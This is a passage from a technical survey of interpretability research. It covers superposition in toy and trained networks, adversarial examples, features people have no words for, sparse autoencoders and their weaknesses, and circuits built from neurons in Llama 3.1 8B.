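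The exact threshold applies only to this model. Scherlis and colleagues found different boundaries for other activation functions and tasks, although very important features generally had their own dimension and unimportant ones were dropped. In their model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, so neurons mix many of them no matter how the axes are rotated. The networks in *Toy Models* often formed small separate groups, such as opposite pairs, so with a suitable rotation each neuron would mix only a few features.

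### A lower limit on interference

However well a network arranges its features, they must overlap by a minimum amount. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d > m$,

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

Shi and colleagues derive this from the table of all dot products between the directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal, giving $d^2/m$. Subtracting $d$ for the diagonal leaves the bound. The three directions at 120 degrees reach it exactly. Their six ordered pairs each have a squared overlap of 0.25, for a total of 1.5, which equals 3(3 − 2)/2.

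With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap must be at least 0.00098, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. One overlap of this size causes little error, but the errors add up when many features are present. If all the features were present at strength 1 and their interference had random signs, the average squared error in reading one of them would be about 49. With only 20 other features present, it would be about 0.02.

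### When the neurons themselves are mixed

The hidden layer in the first toy model has no nonlinear function and therefore no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues also studied a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, $h = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$, using ten features and five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature is present | Neurons in the best network |
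|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | all five monosemantic |
| about 20–50% | three monosemantic, two sharing three features |
| 15% | two monosemantic, three sharing five features |
| 12% | one monosemantic, four sharing six features |
| 5–8% | all five mixed, representing eight features |
| 4% or less | all five mixed, with a pair of neurons for each feature |

Five neurons can form ten pairs, so in the last case there is one pair for each feature. The same architecture and loss can produce only monosemantic neurons, only mixed ones, or both, depending on how rare the features are.

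The task in this version doesn't require the hidden ReLU, which is a serious weakness. If the hidden neurons have a bias, training makes it positive so that they behave linearly. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, using $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. This takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, so the 40 neurons in their network could handle only 20 of the 100 features. All the neurons were monosemantic when each feature was present at least 30% of the time. A few were slightly mixed at 10%, and all were highly mixed at 0.1%. In between, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

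Many of the neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations have mixed causes. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate it most would call it monosemantic. Researchers have found many neurons like this in real language models.

Some neurons mainly corrected the side effects of others. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −0.5 for feature B, and output weights of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the activation is 2. This adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's, which should be 0. When B is −1, the activation is 0.5, which adds 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. A therefore interferes with B much more than B interferes with A. A second neuron detects A and subtracts enough from B's output to make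 the total negative, which the final ReLU turns into zero. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate this second neuron would see that it responds to A, but not that it corrects B's output.

### Why computing costs more than storing

If only a few features are present at once, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. The number of new features it can compute grows much more slowly, because its weights have to specify which output depends on which inputs. Shi and colleagues explain a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute the logical AND of many pairs of features. Suppose a network design must be able to produce $d'$ such outputs in any order, depending on its weights. There are $d'!$ possible orders, so the weights need at least $\log_2(d'!)$ bits to specify one, which is about 18.5 million bits for a million outputs. If the number of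 layers and the precision of each weight are fixed, a network with $m$ neurons per layer can therefore compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ outputs. This limit applies to a design that must handle every order, and a network for one particular task can be smaller.

Hänni and colleagues built a network that computes the AND of pairs of features using shared neurons. Each neuron takes input from a random set of features and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of them are present. The network detects whether two particular features are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. A neuron connected to ten features responds to any of 45 pairs, so it would look meaningless on its own, although the network as a whole computes every AND accurately.

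Training doesn't always find solutions of this kind, even when they exist. According to the survey, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. When the loss was squared error, the networks handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. An earlier experiment seemed to show features sharing neurons under squared error, but other researchers traced its advantage to an unintended linear term in the task.

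The fourth power favours sharing because it penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network has 100 features and can either make an error of 1 on 50 of them and none on the others, or an error of 0.8 on all 100. The squared errors add up to 50 and 64, so dropping half the features is better. The fourth powers add up to 50 and 41, so sharing is better.

### Evidence from trained models

Superposition is much harder to establish in a trained network than in the toy models, because researchers have to infer the features, whereas they created those in the toy models themselves. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition by Prieto and colleagues. It requires that each feature's direction overlap with that of at least one other feature, and that a single decoder be able to read all the features back to within a chosen tolerance. To show that a layer stores more features than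 it has neurons, researchers also have to count the features that can be read back.

Superposition in this sense implies mixed neurons. The dot product of two feature directions adds up one term per neuron, so it can be nonzero only if at least one neuron has a nonzero weight for both features. Neurons can also be mixed without superposition, because rotating perpendicular directions mixes the neurons but keeps the directions perpendicular. Accidental mixing can even make directions overlap when there are plenty of neurons, so overlap alone doesn't show that a shortage of neurons caused it.

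Elhage and colleagues point out that real networks fit the toy models in several ways. Monosemantic and mixed neurons occur in the same layer, and InceptionV1 has a larger share of mixed neurons in its later layers, where the features are probably rarer. But they did not measure how rare the features were, and these patterns are also consistent with the other explanations for mixed neurons.

The neurons that together identify "social security" are more direct evidence of superposition, since each also responds to many unrelated phrases. But Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues mention that each neuron may instead detect a finer property that many phrases share, and that only "social security" may have all of these properties. The features would then align with neurons.

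In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, far more than the number of dimensions in the residual stream. About 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. This is not a count of the model's features, because the researchers chose the number of directions in advance and several may represent the same feature. Many of the directions were interpretable, as superposition predicts, but this is indirect evidence.

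Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts may just detect a word. For example, if a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about money and about rivers, it counts as responding to two unrelated concepts under standard measures. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested this explanation in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* with 407 ambiguous words in nine language models. MLP activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, a Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

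In Ait Hou and Hwa's dataset, about 57% of the input pairs that made neurons look polysemantic shared a word. They had selected ambiguous words, so this figure does not estimate the share in ordinary text. When they corrected for the clearest word detectors in GPT-2, about 10% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic no longer counted as such, which they regard as a lower bound. Most of the flagged neurons still need another explanation, which may or may not be superposition.

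### Superposition and the size of models

As language models get larger, their loss falls along a regular curve known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition helps explain this. They used a toy model similar to that of Elhage and colleagues and adjusted weight decay to control how many features it stored.

When superposition was weak, the network stored only the most common features, and the loss came mainly from the ones it dropped. How fast the loss fell as the width $m$ grew then depended on how common the dropped features were. When superposition was strong, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. The loss fell roughly as $1/m$ over a wide range of feature frequencies, because the average squared overlap between features also falls as $1/m$ when there are many more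 features than dimensions. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss. With weak superposition, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13% if the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the prediction for strong superposition. Token frequencies fall roughly as $1/i$, so under weak superposition the loss would be expected to fall much more slowly.

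The exponent is suggestive, but the study provides little evidence about neurons, because Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined only the unembedding matrix at the end of the model. The directions for tens of thousands of tokens have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions, whatever happens in the MLP layers. These overlaps fell roughly as $1/m$, but so do the overlaps between random directions. Wider models are also usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues expect the layers to contribute a similar share of the loss. They did not solve their toy model mathematically, so the link between superposition and the exponent rests on simulations and an approximate argument.

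Superposition is a plausible cause of many mixed neurons, and Bereska and Gavves adopt it as their working hypothesis. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from superposition and how much comes from rotation or from noise during training. Measuring this would require knowing the directions of the model's features, and the main methods for estimating those directions already assume that there are more features than dimensions.

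## Features for which people have no concept

A neuron can be hard to interpret because it responds to a single property that helps the network make predictions but that people do not normally name. Someone looking through its top examples could easily mistake it for a neuron that responds to several features people could name, which superposition can produce.

### Unexpected but easy to describe

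InceptionV1 has fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and a smooth or blurry area on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these neurons as a surprise, unlike curve detectors, which researchers had expected to find. Many of the photographs that most activate one of them show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a microphone's lattice or a hummingbird's head feathers. But it also responds where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so it detects the change in detail rather than the edge of an object.

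Other tests support this description. When the researchers optimised a varied set of images to activate one of the neurons, every image kept the contrast between fine and coarse patterns. Tests with artificial patterns showed that each neuron responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and that together the neurons cover the full circle. Their strongest inputs come from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine patterns and one for coarse ones, but each detector combines these inputs in a different spatial arrangement. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet have similar neurons, all about 30% of the way through the network.

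Mice seem to have something similar. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, trained a network to predict how cells in the visual cortex respond to images, then used it to make, for each cell, 20 dissimilar images that should all activate it strongly. Many cells needed a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view, but any piece of a certain texture worked in the other. About three quarters of the cells preferred finer detail in the more flexible part. When the mice saw these images, the cells responded on average 75% as strongly as to their single best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%.

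These neurons no longer seem strange once someone has described them, since photographers already use the contrast between a sharp subject and a blurred background. But a method that chooses labels from a fixed list of objects and textures would probably have missed this contrast.

People can also have a word for a property but rely on it less than a network does. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, are biased towards texture, and that making them rely more on shape improved their accuracy and robustness. A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant can show which cue a network relies on. If it relies on texture, its "elephant" neuron may detect wrinkled grey skin. In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) analysed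 more than 150 models and found that more advanced ones relied more on low frequencies, the coarse structure of an image. This suggests that they depend less on fine texture, but not necessarily more on shape, because coarse structure also includes patches of colour.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers also use patterns that people cannot perceive. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image.

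For example, suppose the average is 0.5. If the adversary can lower it by at most 0.2, it stays at 0.3 or above, so the feature is robust. If the adversary can lower it by 0.8, it falls to −0.3, and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not discourage the model from using this second feature.

To test whether such features are enough for classification, the researchers slightly altered each training image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

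| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new class for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The third row is the most surprising, because if every dog in training has the label "cat", a classifier that learned only from what people can see would call every dog in the test a cat. This row also answers the objection that the alterations in the second row might slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels, but with fixed labels the visible features mostly point to the wrong answer.

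Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained on adversarial examples to resist them. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly robust. They conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, explanations of it cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

This is good evidence that classifiers can use patterns invisible to people, but the study did not identify any neuron that tracks one. A pattern can also be useful to one kind of classifier without being a general feature of images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes the stricter standard that a feature should be useful across different ways of training a network.

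### Interference as a rival explanation

Adversarial examples might instead work through interference between overlapping features. Suppose 100 features each overlap by 0.05 with the direction for "cat". An alteration that activates each feature by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the cat reading. A bias of −0.1 would suppress the 0.005 that any one feature adds, but not the total. Ordinary images rarely produce such combinations because they activate few features at once. The alteration would look like noise because it contains a little of many unrelated features, even if people could recognise each one on its own.

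Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Nobody can directly control superposition in a real network, so for ResNet18 they measured how well sparse autoencoders could reconstruct its activations. Reconstruction was better for more robust versions of the network, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, images altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's directions as clean images did, while images altered by a one-step attack activated about the same number as clean images.

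Reconstruction error is an indirect measure, and another measure gives a different result. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bereska and others, who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's directions. By that measure, a network can gain features as it becomes more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used classifiers in which interference is easier to measure. In their simplest model, a matrix $W_e$ maps the input to a hidden layer, and each class $c$ has a direction $w_c$ for reading its score. The small alteration that most favours class $k$ over class $j$ is

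$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

If the directions overlap, this alteration also changes parts of the input that belong to other classes. Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

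They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how attacks affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. However, Shi and colleagues report that the transformers' resistance to attacks stayed low and roughly constant as the layer narrowed. Interference at the output may therefore affect the form an attack takes more than whether an attack exists. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

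The experiment with altered labels does not rule out interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. This requires the two networks to arrange their features similarly, which can happen when they train on similar data. In the toy models of Stevinson and colleagues, the share of attacks that also worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements.

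Both explanations could be partly right. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, people may lack a concept for the pattern itself, whereas if interference is the cause, people may understand every feature involved and find only the combination strange.

### Features that fit no single direction

A feature can also be hard to find because it takes more than one number to represent. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and others found that language models represent days of the week, months and years as circles in two-dimensional planes of activation space. People have words for all of these, but someone who examines one neuron or direction at a time would see only part of the structure.

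Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, starting with Monday. Day $k$ then has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Monday has the value 1 along the first axis, and Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62. A neuron that followed this axis would look like an imprecise Monday detector. The two coordinates together distinguish all seven days, and moving two days ahead is a rotation of about 103 degrees.

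Engels and others replaced the activations in these planes with activations from other inputs, which changed the models' answers on two tasks with fixed wording. This is evidence that the models use the planes, but not that the circle is a single feature. Separate features for each day could also form a circle if they were correlated and the model compressed them into a small space.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) make the more radical proposal of using regions of activation space as the units of analysis. They point out that the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. Suppose an activation $x$ feeds into two neurons that compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2x-3)$. If $x$ is 1, they output (1, 0), and if $x$ is 4, they output (4, 5). Scaling the input changes the direction of the output because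 the second neuron switches on. In InceptionV1, scaling up a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah.

Every ReLU neuron divides the space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, the neurons divide the space into regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the network computes a fixed weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Black and colleagues report that groups of neighbouring polytopes can have a single meaning even where a direction has several, and that polytope boundaries are denser between areas with different meanings.

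Regions describe a ReLU network's computation exactly, but their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Nobody can examine them all, so researchers have to group them and then decide what each group means. Black and colleagues accept that regions are much harder to reason about than directions and are worth the trouble only if they predict more.

### Two meanings or one unnamed property?

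The neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting a single property they share that nobody has thought of, rather than a mix of separate features. Several observations would help to decide which is true.

| Observation | If the neuron is mixed | If it follows one unnamed property |
|---|---|---|
| Varied optimised images | contain recognisable parts of cats and of cars | share a pattern |
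| Artificial images with the suspected property but no cat or car | activate it weakly | activate it strongly |
| Cats and cars without the suspected property | still activate it | no longer activate it |
| Weights from earlier neurons | come from separate groups for cats and cars | come largely from the same group |
| Use by later neurons | other neurons help to separate cats from cars | both have similar effects |
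| Similar neurons in other networks | often combine different things | respond to the same odd combination |

The neuron's optimised images contain whiskers and shiny metal, which suggests that it mixes features. The high-low frequency detectors fit the last column, and their images, weights and counterparts in other networks all support this. It also makes sense that later layers use these detectors, since a change in detail often marks a boundary.

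Comparing networks is probably the weakest test, because two networks trained on similar data may both put the same pair of unrelated features on one neuron simply because those features rarely occur together. The second and third tests are stronger, but someone has to guess the property first. To avoid guessing, researchers could train a program to predict the neuron's responses to cats, then check whether it also predicts which cars activate the neuron most. Success would suggest a shared property even if nobody could name it. Failure would be less informative, because the program might have learned something that applies only to cats.

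No test can completely rule out that a neuron responds to an unnamed property, because "whatever activates this neuron" technically describes one, even though it explains nothing. To be taken seriously, a proposed property should predict the neuron's responses to new images better than the list "cats, foxes or cars" does.

### Inventing words and teaching concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for what models have learned. They assume that people and models divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. For example, calling a unit a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the model's version may differ in ways nobody has yet worked out. Such a word should be general enough to use often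 but specific enough to be informative.

As a demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. Two of the words taught the model human concepts, one for controlling the length of responses and one for making them more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, so that people could use it to find out what that concept includes.

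One objection to coining new words is that people can already describe any concept they understand with a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a word like "house" can become part of "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it does not show that people cannot understand models without them. "High-low frequency detector", for example, is a new term made from familiar words. Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once models surpass people, because such models will know things that people do not.

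They also acknowledge that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it. The best evidence that people can learn a model's concepts comes from chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and others extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. According to Hewitt and colleagues, all four learned them. But each player had won a world championship title, and the researchers had looked for concepts that were both new and teachable. Most people might not be able to learn the same concepts, and AlphaZero may have others that even these players could not learn.

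## Sparse dictionaries and neurons compared as units of analysis

People have to find a model's concept in the network before they can coin a word for it. If superposition is common, single neurons are a poor place to look, so from 2023 much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. In the first comparisons, the directions these learned were easier to describe than neurons. But by 2026 researchers had documented serious problems with sparse autoencoders, and some had gone back to neurons.

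### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each list of activations $x$ as a combination of a few of them. The encoder first computes one coefficient for each direction $i$:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\big)$$

In a trained autoencoder, the ReLU sets most coefficients to zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. The decoder multiplies each direction $d_i$ by its coefficient and adds up the results:

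$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that favours few, small coefficients. Each direction must have length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction.

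The penalty matters because a dictionary with more directions than the layer has neurons can reproduce the same activations in many ways. In the earlier layer with two neurons, the directions for features A, B and C are 120 degrees apart. When A and B are present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. The coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) both reproduce these activations exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. The first set sums to 2 and the second to 3.5, so the penalty favours the first, which has nonzero coefficients only for the features that are present. Each coefficient then follows one feature, while each neuron responds to more than one.

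A single weighted sum and a ReLU cannot always find the best coefficients. In this example, an encoder that uses the feature directions as its weights gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). More powerful methods exist, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the simple encoder in *Towards Monosemanticity*, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

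### Directions and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-block transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 directions and studied one with 4,096 most closely. They left out 460 of its directions, which were active on fewer than one example in a million or on none.

One direction responds to Arabic script. The neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. The direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and someone examining neurons one by one would have missed it.

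To compare typical cases, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 directions and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation and scored how well each level fitted one overall explanation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median dictionary direction scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Weak activations fitted the explanations less well than strong ones.

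An automated test gave the same ranking. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each direction or neuron, and a language model then used the explanation to judge whether the direction or neuron promoted a given token. Its judgments were right 74% of the time for directions and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is stronger evidence than similarity among the texts that activate a direction, because the autoencoder trains only on activations, not on their effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by a different group, had also reported that its learned directions were easier to interpret than neurons on average.

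The texts that activate a direction could also be similar just because of how the data are distributed, as happened with BERT. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in the transformer and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of its directions responded to single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. The original model had therefore gained structure from training that the text alone did not supply.

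The comparison may still have used neurons that were unusually hard to interpret. This model had only 512 of them for a very varied collection of text, so its features probably had to share neurons more than they would in a large model.

It was also unclear whether the method would work on large models. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token. Some represented abstract subjects, such as sarcasm or errors in code. One responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Changing the coefficients of such directions altered the model's output in ways that matched their labels. The researchers acknowledged that their set of directions was incomplete, and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it captured the model's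 computations.

### Splitting, absorption and the missing part

The number of directions chosen for a dictionary affects what each direction means. In the one-layer model, a dictionary with 512 directions had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 directions had three: one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. An even larger dictionary had more than a hundred directions that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

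Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and think that smaller dictionaries summarise groups of similar features. The finer distinctions can be real. For instance, the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so the model can predict from a single digit in base64 that the next token will not start with a digit. But base64 is one unit or three depending on the size of the dictionary, so we cannot use a dictionary to determine how many features the model has.

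Absorption is more misleading. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions, and a text about dogs activates both with a value of 1. Two separate dictionary directions would have coefficients that sum to 2. One direction halfway between them can reproduce the same activations with a coefficient of 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The dictionary's "animal" direction then stays inactive for dogs, and its top examples don't reveal this exception because they are all about other animals. David Chanin and others have documented this failure in trained dictionaries.

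Dictionaries can also differ from one training run to the next. Bricken and colleagues found close counterparts of their best examples in a second transformer with a different random start, with correlations of 0.91 for Arabic and 0.85 for base64, but they had chosen these directions for close study. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2025 studies in which dictionaries depended strongly on their initial weights and training settings.

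Dictionaries also reconstruct activations incompletely. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, or 5.5% with the largest dictionary. For Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Anyone who traces a computation through a dictionary has to include the unexplained part as an error term that nobody can interpret.

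### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests would reveal a dictionary that had found the wrong directions. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known features that shared 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on it.

When all the features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One recovered only three out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. When the features varied in frequency, as they probably do in language, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four types still explained about 71% of the variance. The figure of at least 65%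 for Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore little evidence that its dictionary recovered the model's own features.

Real activations have no known answer to check against, so the team compared ordinary dictionaries with deliberately limited ones. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, called soft-frozen, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed fixed at random values. The main experiments used dictionaries of 73,728 directions on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

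| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Limited dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic score for interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about the model's answer without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The experiment is stronger evidence against these tests than against the dictionaries. A high score is clearly not enough to show that a dictionary has found the right directions, but the limited dictionaries were less random than they may sound. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.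 In the first two versions, the encoder was also free to learn when each direction should be active.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model. They leave no reconstruction error and do not depend on how someone trained a second network. The usual objection to using them is that a computation spread over many mixed neurons would be impossible to follow. Arora and colleagues tested this by looking for circuits, small sets of units that together carry out one task.

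Their main task was to choose a singular or plural verb in Llama 3.1 8B. The inputs came in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the measure $m$ was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they replaced every unit outside it with its average over the dataset. In a second test, they did the reverse and replaced only the units in the circuit. If $M$ is the intact model, $\bar{C}$ is everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ means that every unit has its average value, the two scores are

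$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every unit is set to its average value. If the difference is 3.8 when only the units outside the circuit are set to their averages, faithfulness is 0.95, where a perfect circuit would score 1. If it is 0.2 when only the circuit's units are set to their averages, completeness is 0.05, where a perfect circuit would score 0.

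Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by counting the entries of the MLP's output as neurons. Those entries have no privileged basis, because the matrix $W_2$ has already mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before $W_2$ instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, though they were still somewhat larger than circuits made of dictionary directions.

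The remaining gap came from the way of choosing units. The standard method, Integrated Gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one input to its value on the other, and averages the gradient over the steps. This took ten backward passes and gives noisy estimates in deep models. The team switched to a method called RelP, which needs only one. RelP scores a unit $v$ as

$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

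where $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs of a pair. It computes the derivative in a copy of the model that holds the nonlinear parts fixed at their values for $x$. If a neuron's activation is 2 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and the derivative is 0.4, its score is 0.6.

Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two terms that both depend on the input. For example, if $h = x \cdot x$ and $x = 3$, the output is 9, but the input times the gradient is 3 × 6 = 18, which counts the same effect twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product.

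With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, and neurons did as well as dictionary directions. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs did, even when units were selected without using pairs of inputs.

The model needs more than these 200 neurons to choose the verb. The attention layers kept working normally, and the other MLP neurons were held at average values, which carry whatever the test sentences have in common. The circuit therefore accounts for the difference between singular and plural, but not for the model's ability to continue a sentence. The connections were far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

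### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then used the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to test whether plain neurons form separate groups for its two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic had earlier found such groups of units when they traced questions of this kind in another model with cross-layer transcoders. These are learned dictionaries that imitate the computation of the MLP layers.

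In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens. They removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, which left 257 for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups. To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and checked the model's answer.

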